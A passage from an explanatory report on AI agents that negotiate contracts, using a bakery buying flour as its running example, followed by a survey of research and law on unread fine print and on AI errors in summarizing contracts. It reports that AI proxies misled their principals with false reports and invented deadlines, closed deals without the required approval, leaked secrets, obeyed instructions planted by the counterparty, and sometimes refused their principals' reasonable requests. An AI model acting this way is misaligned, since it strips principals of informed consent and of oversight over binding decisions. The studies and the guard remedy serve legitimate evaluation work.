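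Jared Curhan, a co-author, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however rudely the other behaves. A large retailer might therefore lose little by sending a cold proxy to negotiate with a small supplier that depends on it, while the supplier would have more to lose by being cold in return.

According to 凤凰网, Vaccaro sees two possible effects on inequality. A capable proxy could bargain expertly for people who have never had the time to learn how or the money to hire someone. But if the people with the most resources also get the best proxies, their advantage will grow. Vouchers like the ones Krier proposes could help people pay for a good model, but they would do less for someone who has one and writes poor instructions.

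Companies that supply AI proxies could narrow that second gap with ready-made instructions they had tested on thousands of negotiations. The bakery owner would probably get cheaper flour, but she would be letting the company decide how hard to push, when to give way and how much risk of losing the deal to accept.

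## What happens when the person must approve: three experiments

A bakery owner who doesn't want the company that supplies her proxy to decide how hard it bargains could have the proxy bring her the offers, or at least the final contract, and do nothing binding until she agrees. She would then regain the chance to refuse, which she lost by setting an $0.80 threshold. Three experiments published in 2026 tested such arrangements. In one, people who kept control of an AI negotiator seem to have earned less as a group than people who could let it act alone. In the other two, proxies that were supposed to report to someone often misled that person or didn't ask.

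### Trading chips with AI help

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. (This is a different Zhu from the one who simulated car and phone sales.) Each player starts with colored chips. Each color is worth a different amount to each player, and players know only their own values. On each turn, one player proposes a swap, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine turns, and players earn a bonus based on how much the value of their chips grew.

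Suppose a red chip is worth 20 cents to you and 50 cents to a player called Bear, while a green chip is worth 60 cents to you and 30 cents to Bear. If you swap three red for three green, you gain $1.20 and Bear gains $0.60. If you give seven red for three green, you gain $0.40 and Bear gains $2.60. The second trade looks lopsided and earns you less, but it raises the group's total gain from $1.80 to $3.00.

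Each person played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each:

- An adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept, edit or ignore.
- A coach waited for the player to draft a move and then commented on it.
- A delegate made the move itself. The player could read its reasons but couldn't stop it.

All three ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could decline the help on any turn and play by themselves, and the other players couldn't tell whether they had used it.

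Afterwards, 44% of the players said they would choose the adviser if they played again, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% no AI at all. One player who chose the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

The groups' earnings showed the opposite pattern. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 54% of the largest possible total gain. Access to the delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for the three comparisons (p rose from 0.033 to 0.10).

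The evidence that the delegate beat the adviser is therefore fairly weak. The delegate's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points, and the adviser's from −7 to 8. The estimate for the delegate also looks a little high, because it implies that these groups achieved about 62% of the possible gain. Groups made up entirely of AI players achieved 59.5% in simulation, and people with a delegate used it for only about half of their offers.

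### Did people throw away good offers?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the results to what they call a human filter, in which the AI suggested good trades but people ignored them or scaled them back. Accepted offers made with the adviser were worth an average of 3.20 to the two traders combined, compared with 2.68 for those that players with an adviser wrote alone. Players edited 29% of the adviser's offers, and made the trade smaller more often than larger. Only about 30% changed an offer after hearing from the coach. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players kept their first decision 96% of the time, even when the coach disagreed.

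For the adviser, though, this filter looks too weak to explain the gap. Players asked the adviser for help with 55% of their offers, so they edited only about 16% of all offers. Their edits removed about half a chip on average from trades that typically involved 12 or 13 chips. They also bypassed the delegate slightly more often than the adviser.

The trades that the AI proposed were about as good in both kinds of game, with 158 worth 3.20 each in adviser games and 160 worth 3.29 each in delegate games. The trades that people proposed without the AI differed much more, with 157 worth 2.68 each in adviser games and 186 worth 3.11 each in delegate games. These trades account for nearly nine-tenths of the difference in total gains between the two kinds of game.

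Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's bolder offers improved the market for everyone. They also concede that skilled bargainers may have chosen to play alone when the only help available was a delegate they couldn't overrule. Some of the lost gains may have come from time pressure rather than the need for approval. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond. Someone with an adviser had to read the advice and decide in the time left, while someone with a delegate had nothing more to do.

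If people really did filter out good trades, whether that was a mistake depends on why they did it. Zhu and colleagues describe people's preference for small, even swaps both as a habit that lowers their payoff and as a way to build trust, which the payoff doesn't measure. The second reading is plausible in ordinary life but has little support in this game. The players used animal names and spent about an hour on the whole study, so they had hardly any relationship to protect. When they explained their choice of AI help, they mostly mentioned control, trust, effort and results.

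A player might still dislike lopsided trades for their own sake, might enjoy making the decisions, or might have doubted the AI. The researchers had deliberately not told anyone that it was better at the game than most people. A follow-up could give players the AI's record and show them how much each suggestion would earn. Players who then accepted the suggestions would have been mistaken, by their own standards, to refuse them before, while those who still refused would presumably want something besides the bonus.

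The bakery owner could likewise turn down the flour contract for good or bad reasons. She might not want to leave her wholesaler over 12 cents a kilogram because he gave her credit the year her oven broke. Or she might misread the renewal clause and think it runs for ten years. She would defend the first decision and want someone to talk her out of the second. Either way, she gives up $2,880 a year on paper and the miller loses his $1,920.

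### A user who consults and consents

Zhu's players approved single moves in a game without conversation. Pan and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing a proxy that negotiates in words and returns to the person for approval. It covered 11,200 runs with eight models and seven games. In one game, a buyer and a seller haggle over an item that is worth $90 to one and $40 to the other. In another, two campers divide food, water and firewood.

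In the main comparison, one proxy had a user and the other worked only from written instructions. The first proxy asked its user for guidance at the start and could consult the user again during the bargaining. The user had to approve any deal before it became final. The user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, relied on the proxy to learn how the bargaining was going, but the system displayed the exact terms at the end.

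Adding a user to one side raised that side's payout by 13.7% on average. This is consistent with Zhu's result, because Zhu measured the whole group's gain and Pan measured one side's. In the $40-to-$90 game, the side's payout rose by 36%, and every extra dollar came from the other party. In the two games where both sides could gain by trading things they valued differently, the user made no significant difference. So the users seem to have made their proxies tougher without helping them find better trades. If both sides in a price negotiation had such users, much of the benefit would have to cancel out.

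The simulated users were also unusually good principals because they knew exactly what every outcome was worth to them, answered immediately and were never busy with other work. A real owner might give vaguer advice and benefit less from it.

Reporting to a user also gave proxies opportunities to mislead that user. In 14.3% of runs, proxies made false reports, invented actions or made up reasons to hurry. One proxy told its user that it would finalize the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. A baker serving customers at that moment would have lost her right to refuse the deal.

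The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Without Haiku, the average falls to about 9%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 still misled its user in 16% of runs, so the problem isn't limited to small or old models. A language model did the counting, and it agreed well, though not perfectly, with one researcher's labels for 20 negotiations.

The correlation between misleading conduct and payout was close to zero, so proxies that misled their principals did not earn more for them. Higher payouts therefore cannot excuse the conduct, and a principal cannot detect it by looking for unusually good or bad deals.

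### "I'll leave it to you"

Busy people may not give their proxies much guidance. Pan and colleagues therefore tested a passive user, who answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you." They also tested a user who gave real guidance at the start and then became passive.

| User's role | Change in payout compared with no user | Runs in which the proxy misled its user | Runs in which it behaved badly toward the other side |
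|---|---|---|---|
| Guides throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |
| Guides at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| No user | – | – | 2.6% |

The passive user gained nothing, yet the proxy misled this user in 8.6% of runs. In one run, it said it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system" for finalizing the deal. Pressure from a demanding user can't explain this behavior, because the passive user made no requests or objections.

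The passive user is the most worrying case for anyone who relies on approval to make a contract the principal's own. A company could truthfully record that it consulted the bakery owner four times and that she replied each time, even if her replies didn't get her a better price on flour and some of what she was told might have been false. The log would look much the same if she had thought hard about each question.

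Guidance at the start, by contrast, produced about half of the full gain in payout, but the proxy misled these users about as often as it misled passive users. Ten minutes of careful guidance before the bargaining may help the user more than several distracted replies during it.

### What the consent step added

Pan and colleagues also removed the final consent step for four of the models but kept the consultation. The proxies then misled their users in 4.3% of runs, down from 13.4%, and payouts stayed about the same. At first glance, asking for consent seems to make proxies mislead users more often and to bring no benefit.

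The researchers give a less alarming explanation. A proxy that needs consent has to describe the deal and may describe it wrongly, whereas one that can close the deal alone has less to say. Its user hears fewer falsehoods, but partly because the user is told less overall. A bakery owner whose proxy never told her about the liability clause wouldn't be better informed than one whose proxy described it badly.

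The similar payouts should also be interpreted with caution, because they are averages over simple games, and a refusal matters most in the unusual run where something has gone wrong. In one such run, two proxies were dividing books, hats and a ball. The other side offered both hats and kept the rest. The user's proxy reported an offer of both hats and the ball, and the user approved. When the system displayed the actual terms, the proxy blamed the system for the difference and asked the user to approve the version it had described. The user noticed that the ball was missing and refused.

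Consent worked here because the terms on the screen came from the system rather than the proxy, and because the user only had to count a few toys. The same user might not have noticed that a guarantee was missing from twelve pages of supply terms.

Letting users see the whole exchange between the two proxies didn't make the proxies more accurate. The proxies told their users something misleading in 13.9% of those runs. This figure doesn't measure what the users believed, so a transcript could still protect someone who checked it, but it's unclear how many real people would.

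### When the proxy must ask

In Pan's games, the system enforced consent. Liu used mandates like the bakery's to test whether proxies ask for approval when their instructions require it. In one scenario, a man named Ethan has a $5,450 hospital bill. His proxy may agree to any amount up to $2,650, must ask him before agreeing to an amount between $2,650 and $3,600, and may never go higher. It must also ask before sharing his pay stubs, and must not mention his recent inheritance.

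Asking took only one of the proxy's ten turns, and a simulated principal answered immediately, approving any offer within the current limit. The test therefore measured whether the proxy asked, and had little to do with whether a person would decide wisely. Although asking was easy, proxies closed a deal in the ask-first band or shared a protected document without permission in 2% to 23% of episodes, depending on the model.

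In 30% of the situations, the principal made the limit stricter during the bargaining. Suppose the bakery owner, whose original limit was $0.90, hears on the second day that her wholesaler has cut his price to $0.84. She tells her proxy never to go above that. A deal at $0.87 would have been permissible the day before, but now it is worse than staying with her wholesaler. Of the agreements that Liu's proxies made after such a change, 13% satisfied only the old limit and another 2% satisfied neither. Most of these bad deals therefore came from proxies acting on instructions that the principal had replaced.

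This is a problem for any system that treats a mandate as something to set up once. The owner had corrected the mandate, so she would reasonably think she controlled the price. A record of her instructions would support that belief, but the contract would still be at $0.87.

Most proxies rarely asked for approval of an amount that the counterparty hadn't offered. This happened in at most 7% of episodes for 16 of the 17 models, but in 27% for the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. Liu notes that some of these requests concerned the proxy's own planned counteroffer, so not all of them were false reports. Even so, the principal could wrongly believe that a deal was available.

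Overall, 48% of agreements involved a breach, ranging from 18% to 96% depending on the model. Most of the breaches were probably disclosures. Averaged across the models, proxies revealed the principal's limit in about 34% of episodes and a sensitive personal fact in 15%. They exceeded their authority in 12% and agreed to terms worse than the limit in 5%. Final approval could catch a deal that is unauthorized or worse than the limit, but it comes too late to prevent a disclosure. By the time Ethan sees the proposed settlement, the hospital may already know about his inheritance and have adjusted its terms accordingly.

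Models also sometimes obeyed instructions the counterparty had planted in its messages, so a required approval can fail because of the other side's conduct too.

The tasks were difficult but possible. A simple rule-based program reached the right outcome without a breach in 92% of scenarios, while the best open-weight language model did so in 75% and the worst in 6%. The program had some advantage because its author knew how the scenarios labeled sensitive documents.

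### A guard that the proxy cannot talk its way past

Liu tried three remedies on Qwen3.5-9B, which ranked near the middle of the 17 models. The first was a checklist of an agent's duties for the proxy to work through before every action. The second was a set of loyalty rules from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) requiring the proxy to treat the counterparty as an adversarial stranger. The third was a guard, written in ordinary code, that checks binding steps against the mandate. The guard can block a step even when the proxy has misread or forgotten a written rule.

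| Remedy | Episodes ending in a deal | Authority exceeded | Terms worse than the limit | Something confidential disclosed | Right outcome, no breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 12% | 4% | 54% | 30% |
| Checklist of duties | 55% | 8% | 3% | 49% | 30% |
| Li and Shi's loyalty rules | 26% | 3% | 3% | 35% | 23% |
| Code guard | 54% | 2% | 0% | 57% | 33% |

The guard nearly eliminated unauthorized deals and reduced the number of agreements only slightly. It didn't reduce disclosures because it never read the proxy's messages. As a result, the share of episodes with the right outcome and no breach barely rose, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. The loyalty rules reduced disclosures more than the other remedies did, but the proxy then reached fewer than half as many deals.

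The guard would be very useful to the bakery owner because it would stop a contract at $0.85 until she approved it. But it would let the original contract through, because no number in her mandate concerns liability. A guard can enforce only limits that someone has written in a form code can check. Liu's scenarios involve a single amount of money plus a few documents and secrets, so they don't test how a proxy would handle a term the principal forgot to mention.

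### Keeping secrets from the principal

A proxy that guards secrets too strictly can also withhold information its principal needs to decide whether to approve an agreement. Li and Shi's benchmark, PrincipalBench, penalizes a proxy both for betraying its principal's secrets and for refusing its principal's reasonable requests. In one kind of item, the principal asks for a summary of their own notes, and the proxy fails if it declines because it treats the notes as confidential.

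Nine of the 13 models failed in at most 20% of cases. Three others, including GPT-5, failed in more than half, almost entirely because they refused too often. These three rarely leaked secrets, so a test that counted only leaks would have ranked them among the most loyal. But if one of them negotiated for a bakery owner, she could be unable to find out what she was approving.

The loyalty rules sometimes made this confusion worse, since a proxy told to distrust strangers could treat its principal as one. In Li and Shi's test of 12 items, the proxy wrongly refused in nine. Labeling each message with the person it was for reduced that to three. The sample is tiny, but the remedy is easy to apply and makes sense, because a proxy talking to two parties has to keep track of which one it works for.

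### Deals that are easy to approve

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* points to a different weakness in approval. In its marketplace test, AI buyers negotiated with an AI seller over a single product. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, closed nearly every deal but captured almost none of the available surplus for their users. Three of the four usually gathered information and made counteroffers, but still ended up close to the highest price their users would accept. Telling the models to advocate for the user helped somewhat, most of all with GPT-5.4.

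Such a deal would pass every check described so far. Suppose the bakery's proxy returned with a price of $0.89, honestly reported and inside the ask-first band. The owner would choose between $0.89 and the $0.90 she already pays. She would be right to approve, and the miller, who would have gone down to $0.70, would keep nearly all of the surplus. Requiring her approval protects her against deals that are worse than no deal, but it does little about a deal that is much worse than it could have been, unless she is prepared to send the proxy back to try again.

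Better training can improve the bargaining itself. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on six kinds of negotiation, including Microsoft's two. As a buyer, the model opened below its target price in 3% of negotiations before training and 78% after. Its average results across the six kinds then matched those of much larger GPT models. The poor deals in Microsoft's test therefore probably result more from companies training assistants to be agreeable than from any fixed limit on what AI can do.

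It is less certain whether a proxy can learn to bargain hard and stay honest with its own principal. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4.7, whose training included business skills and resistance to adversaries. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and dropped the training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Li and Shi see this as a sign of a deeper trade-off, related to the one they found between leaking secrets and refusing too much.

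Pan and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that the trade-off is unavoidable. Proxies that misled their users got no better deals than those that didn't, and the most honest of the eight models still earned 9.6% more when it had a user to guide it. An owner would have reason to choose that model over Haiku, which gained 19% from having a user but misled that user in half of its runs. To make that choice, she would need to know how much each model gains from having a user and how often it misleads that user, and she couldn't learn either from approving deals herself.

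## Consent to contracts nobody reads

People approved contracts without reading them long before AI proxies existed. Most of these contracts are standard forms, such as the terms of a phone plan or a software license. American courts generally hold people to any terms they had a chance to read, under a rule called the duty to read. Yet *Contract Law and the Control of Standardised Terms in Consumer Contracts* (Whitford, 1995) described a consensus among American scholars that agreeing to a standard form does not by itself justify enforcing it. These scholars disagree about what else could justify it, and their answers bear on the case of the bakery owner, who also never read her flour contract.

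### How few people read

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) measured how many people look at a software license before they buy. The study followed 45,091 American households that visited the websites of 66 software companies in January 2007. A program the households had installed recorded each page they opened and how long they stayed. All the companies posted their licenses online, and none made customers agree to one during checkout, so people who opened a license did so by choice.

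Many visitors had come for a manual or an amusing advertisement rather than to shop, so the researchers counted visitors in several ways, from anyone who viewed two pages to people who began to pay. They counted all of one person's visits to the same company during the month as one.

| Type of visitor | Visitors | Opened the license | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software seller, at least two pages | 63,272 | 53 | 0.08% |
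| Software seller, at least five pages | 40,697 | 49 | 0.12% |
| Software seller, began to pay | 3,534 | 6 | 0.17% |
| Free software, at least two pages | 11,010 | 42 | 0.38% |

Even these figures overstate how often people read licenses, because spending one second on the license page counted as reading. Half of the people who opened a seller's license left within about 30 seconds, although the average license had 2,277 words and would take eight to ten minutes to read.

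Only six of the people who began to pay read the license, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.37%. Some customers may have known the terms from an earlier purchase, and the data are nearly twenty years old. But Bakos and colleagues later extended the study to 90 companies and again found one or two readers in a thousand. Shoppers rarely learned about licenses elsewhere, either. The researchers checked 25 popular consumer and technology sites and found only three shoppers who had opened a page about license terms, and one of those pages was a mock license.

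People read little even when the terms are on the screen. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016), 543 students signed up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child. The law professor Jeff Sovern notes that users without children would remain bound until 2050. Another clause let NameDrop share data with employers and the National Security Agency.

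Nearly three-quarters of the students skipped the privacy policy by clicking a "quick join" button. Nobody could skip the terms of service, which take about 16 minutes to read, but students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. In the end, 93% agreed to the terms, and 98% missed the planted clauses.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, using a clause that asked for a kidney instead of a child. 83% accepted, and only four people mentioned the kidney when asked about their concerns. The other 496 may not all have missed it, since someone who took the clause for a joke might not have mentioned it. Participants also believed they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had less reason to be careful than real customers.

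Half of the older participants spent less than 32 seconds on terms that take at least 16 minutes to read. Yet in another part of the survey, participants said they spent an average of 12 to 13 minutes on the terms of real social networks. Surveys that only ask people whether they read contracts are therefore of little use.

### When not reading makes sense

No court would let NameDrop collect a kidney, so the people who missed that clause lost nothing by it. Ordinary terms can cost money, but reading them costs time. Reading pays when

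$$p \, q \, L > w \, t$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a bad term will cause you a loss, $L$ is the size of that loss, and $q$ is the chance that reading would let you avoid it. Reading takes $t$ hours, and $w$ is the value of an hour of your time.

Suppose you are buying a $64 program, the median price in Bakos and colleagues' sample, and its license takes ten minutes to read. If your time is worth $20 an hour, reading costs you $3.33. Say there is a 2% chance that a bad term will cost you the full $64, and a 50% chance that reading would prevent that loss, since you would also have to understand the term and find a better seller. Reading then saves you 64 cents on average. The chance of a loss would have to exceed 10% before reading was worthwhile, and also reading the licenses of two rival programs would triple the time.

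The flour contract is different because more money is at stake. Suppose reading its twelve pages would take the owner an hour, which she values at $50. If she thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that they contain a term costing her $3,364 a year, and she could still change it, reading is worth $168 to her, so she should read the contract. But cheap bargaining could bring her a hundred small contracts a year, and reading them all would cost her $5,000 in time. Reading most of them would probably not be worth the hour.

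The calculation also assumes that she knows the odds. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, concluded from an online field experiment that deep uncertainty about the risk explains the apparent inconsistency of people who say they care about privacy but readily give their data away. Someone who skips the terms may therefore care a good deal about them but have no idea whether reading them would help.

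### Readers who protect everyone else

Not reading contracts can make sense for each buyer and still hurt all of them, because a seller gains nothing from better terms if nobody compares them. In their 1979 article *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, Schwartz and Wilde argued that not every buyer has to compare terms for the market to work. If enough careful buyers would leave over a bad term, a seller will improve it to keep them, and everyone else gets the better term too. Economists call these careful buyers an informed minority.

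The theory works only if sellers find it too expensive to identify the careful buyers or to write separate contracts for them. Careful buyers must also want roughly the same terms as everyone else.

Bakos and colleagues worked out how large the minority would have to be. In the simplest case, every reader leaves over a bad term and nobody else notices. A seller then does better with good terms only if the share of readers, $\gamma$, satisfies

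$$\gamma > \frac{c_G - c_B}{P - c_B}$$

where $P$ is the price and $c_G$ and $c_B$ are the seller's costs per customer with good and bad terms. Say a company has 1,000 customers for its $64 program and includes a year of technical support, which costs it $12.80 per customer. If it has no other costs, it earns $51,200. If it drops the support and loses one reader, it earns $63,936. It would need 200 readers, or 20% of its customers, before keeping the support paid off.

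The 20% is based on what software companies typically charged for a year's support, which is probably more than the support cost them. But even if it cost them only a tenth of that price, 2% of customers would have to read the terms, more than ten times the share that Bakos and colleagues found. A minority as small as the one they found could protect only terms that cost the seller almost nothing.

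Unread terms aren't always bad. About three-quarters of the companies in an earlier sample of licenses included free support, so something other than readers must have restrained them, probably concern for their reputation. In 2009 a consumer website noticed that Facebook had changed its terms to users' disadvantage, the news media picked up the story, and Facebook backed down. One reader with an audience can thus get a company to change its terms, but this is little help with a small company whose terms no journalist would write about.

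### Requiring sellers to explain

Legislators have often responded by making businesses tell customers more. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) found several hundred such statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. Similar rules cover mortgages, surgery, pawnshops and the sale of dogs. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that the rules address a real problem, since people have to make complicated choices when dealing with experienced opponents, but they object that too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must pick the right facts, businesses must present them clearly even when they would rather not, and customers must notice, understand and use them. If each of those five steps worked 80% of the time, all five would work together only about a third of the time.

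Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure can do harm, because legislators who have required a notice may feel they have dealt with the problem and pass nothing better. They argue that forcing businesses to supply information in a standard package rarely improves decisions, not that information itself is useless.

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested whether better-written privacy notices help readers, using a fake online health survey. The survey claimed to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases and asked about risky sexual behavior, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. Each respondent saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy. Some versions had clearer titles, examples and layout, and the experiment also tested a box warning of the least expected practices. None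 of the techniques left respondents better informed or changed their behavior, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2016).

That result is discouraging, but it concerns one kind of notice. People who had decided to help with medical research may have trusted the researchers whatever the policy said. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a review of earlier studies for the British government, lists summary tables, shorter text, icons and explanations at the moment of decision as promising ways to improve understanding. In the report on its own experiments, *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms*, the team notes that the share of people who open the terms ranges from under 1% to about 20% across studies.

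Defenders can also point to the American Truth in Lending Act, which made lenders state interest rates in a standard form. A 1971 study cited by Bakos and colleagues found that the share of families who could accurately estimate their own rate rose from 14% to 21% after the law took effect. The improvement was modest, and an interest rate is a price, which is the easiest kind of term to notice.

Others prefer disclosure because the alternative is government-written terms. Marotta-Wurgler's *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* explains that the American Law Institute took this view in its principles for software contracts. The drafters also hoped that disclosure would create an informed minority. That hope looks misplaced, because Ayres and Schwartz's *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* reports Marotta-Wurgler's finding that making customers click "I agree" beside a link to the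 license raised readership by only 0.36%.

The defenders' case seems strongest for a single important number, or for terms that journalists and regulators will read on customers' behalf. It is weaker for a twelve-page contract that only the bakery owner will receive.

### What could stand in for understanding

Karl Llewellyn thought courts should stop pretending that people agree to clauses they haven't read. In 1960 he wrote that a customer agrees specifically to the few terms the parties bargained over, such as the price, and to the general type of deal. The customer also gives "a blanket assent (not a specific assent)" to whatever else is on the form, as long as it isn't unreasonable or indecent and doesn't undercut the bargained terms, which is for a judge to decide.

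Margaret Jane Radin argued in *Boilerplate* (2013) that accepting unread terms isn't consent, because a person can't agree to give up a right without knowing it is at stake. In her view, calling this "assent" degrades the idea of agreement. Radin also saw a political harm. When millions of people sign away their access to the courts in the same unread clause, the company has in effect replaced the legislature's rules with its own.

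Radin seems right about the word "assent." Ordinary people partly agree. Wilkinson-Ryan, a scholar of law and psychology, found that most of them consider consent to fine print less meaningful than consent to negotiated terms. But Llewellyn could give up the word and keep his rule. Someone who buys a toaster wants the sale to be valid but doesn't want to negotiate which court would hear a dispute about it. Radin and Llewellyn's substantive disagreement is over who should fill in the rest of the contract, and how far a judge should trust the seller to do it.

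Relying on judges also has a practical weakness, because most customers never go to court. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) found in four studies that unread clauses have a harmful psychological effect on people who later discover that a seller deceived them. A clause that persuades customers they have no case can protect the seller even if a court would have thrown it out.

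Ayres and Schwartz propose that the law focus on customers' mistaken expectations. Sellers in mass markets would regularly survey their customers about the contract. A term at least as good as the median customer expected would be enforceable, even if the seller buried it in the contract. A worse term would be enforceable only if the seller put it in a standard warning box that listed the most important surprises first.

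A company has good reason to correct customers who think its terms are worse than they are, because they may not buy, but it has no such reason to correct customers who think the terms are better. When Ayres and Schwartz surveyed 242 Facebook users, they found that many of the terms matched or beat users' expectations, but most users were too optimistic about several others, including the privacy of their "public" posts.

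The median is a rough standard, since nearly half of customers could expect better terms than the contract gives and get no warning. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's results also cast doubt on the warning box. Ayres and Schwartz could answer that people would learn to notice the box after seeing the same border on many contracts, which a single experiment can't test.

Courts and legislatures can also control the terms directly. American courts may refuse to enforce a clause as unconscionable if it is shockingly one-sided and the customer had no real opportunity to understand or avoid it. Some statutes go further and ban particular clauses. Idaho, Montana and North Carolina refused to enforce clauses in consumer contracts that dictated where customers had to sue. Ayres and Schwartz dislike open-ended review by judges, because there is no settled theory of which terms are fair and businesses can't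 predict which ones courts will enforce. A ban on a specific clause avoids that uncertainty, but it also applies to customers who would have accepted the clause for a lower price.

### When every contract is different

All these remedies developed around forms that thousands of people sign. Suppose instead that the miller's proxy negotiates separately with the proxies of 1,000 bakeries, and no two contracts are the same.

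The informed minority would then protect nobody else. Schwartz and Wilde's argument relied on the expense of identifying careful buyers and writing separate contracts for them, and AI makes both cheap. The miller's proxy could offer full liability to the few bakeries that ask about it and the $1,560 limit to the rest. Even if every bakery had an AI system that read each clause, the system would still need information about which clauses mattered to that bakery. Bad publicity would also be much less effective, because a journalist who found one harsh contract couldn't tell readers whether theirs was the same.

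Bans on specific terms would carry over best to agreements negotiated by AI proxies. A statute that voids a clause applies however the parties arrived at it, and nobody has to compare contracts. The usual drawback is that a ban also rules out trades some parties would want. If the law forbade limits on liability, a bakery with little risk of a bad delivery could no longer accept limited liability from its supplier in exchange for cheaper flour.

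Courts would find it harder to police unfair terms in contracts negotiated by AI proxies than in standard forms. A ruling on a standard form can help everyone who signed it, but a ruling on an individually negotiated contract would help only the customer who challenged it. The seller could also argue that the customer had a real choice, since her own proxy did the bargaining. A similar argument is possible under European Union law on unfair terms in consumer contracts, which exempts individually negotiated terms. A company could claim that any clause negotiated by two proxies was exempt, even if the customer had never heard of it. Britain removed that exemption in 2015, and other countries may need to do the same.

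Llewellyn's rule would also need to change, because if proxies bargain over everything, no fine print remains for a judge to examine. Courts could keep the rule's purpose by counting as bargained terms only those the principal decided personally, which for the bakery owner means the price. A judge could then ask whether the liability clause undercuts that price. At a risk of one in ten a year, it arguably does, because the clause then costs her more than the lower price saves. But the miller may have had no way to know her risk, and losing the clause because of that risk would be hard on him. Radin's objection would also remain, since the owner knew no more about the clause than a toaster buyer does.

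Ayres and Schwartz's survey wouldn't work without a common contract to ask about, but their idea of warning only about surprises might work better, because a proxy could ask its principal what she expects instead of relying on the median customer. If it asked the bakery owner who pays when a delivery is contaminated, she would probably say the supplier, because her wholesaler always has. The proxy would then put the liability clause at the top of its warnings to her.

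Somebody would still have to think to ask her about contamination, and a company that earned commission from the miller might prefer not to. She could also ignore the warning, as Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents seem to have done. But she could learn from hers that one bad delivery would leave her $38,440 out of pocket, whereas their box described what might happen to some survey answers.

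## AI summaries of contracts

Even if the bakery owner's proxy listed the liability clause first among its warnings, she would still depend on its description of that clause. Someone without time to read twelve pages of supply terms will probably read an AI-written summary of a few lines instead, and her approval can be no better informed than that summary. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found frequent errors in AI descriptions of legal documents, but the realistic alternative for most people is to read nothing.

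### Four ways to misreport a clause

Suppose the liability clause in the flour contract reads in full:

> If a delivery is late or contaminated, the Seller will refund its price, provided that the Buyer reports the problem in writing within 48 hours of delivery. To the extent permitted by law, the Seller has no further liability for that delivery.

An AI system could misreport it in at least four ways.

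| Error | Faulty summary | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | "The miller replaces contaminated flour within two days." | She keeps no spare flour. |
| Omission of a material term | "The miller refunds a bad delivery if you report it within 48 hours." | She doesn't know that she would bear the other $38,440 of the loss. |
| Lost condition | "For a bad delivery, the miller owes you a refund and nothing more." | She reports contamination on the third day and gets no refund. |
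| Overstated certainty | "You can never recover more than the price of the delivery." | She never asks a lawyer, although a court might refuse to enforce the limit. |

She could catch the invented replacement or the word "never" by comparing the summary with the clause. The omission and the lost condition are harder to catch, because there is no sentence in the summary for her to check.

What a contract summary can safely leave out depends on the reader. Researchers usually grade summaries against a list of clauses that experts consider important, so the resulting error rates don't show how often a summary omits something that matters to a particular principal.

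### How often AI systems make these errors

*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) has the most detailed figures for contracts. Four models each searched 510 commercial contracts for 41 types of clause, which experts had already marked, and reported what they found. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the answers with the experts' versions. The last three columns of the table cover only clauses that the model correctly found.

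| Model | Reported a clause that was absent | Missed a clause that was present | Wrong content: numbers | Wrong content: obligations and rights | Wrong content: dates and periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19% | 5% | 68% | 67% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 12% | 70% | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 11% | 67% | 69% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 18% | 74% | 74% | 35% |

Readers would probably be misled less often than the content figures suggest. The grader had to reject an answer if it left out an exception the experts had included or included one they had left out, so a model could lose marks for being more thorough than the experts. Nobody checked the grader's decisions against a lawyer's. The models also had to report clauses rather than write a short summary, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are about a year old.

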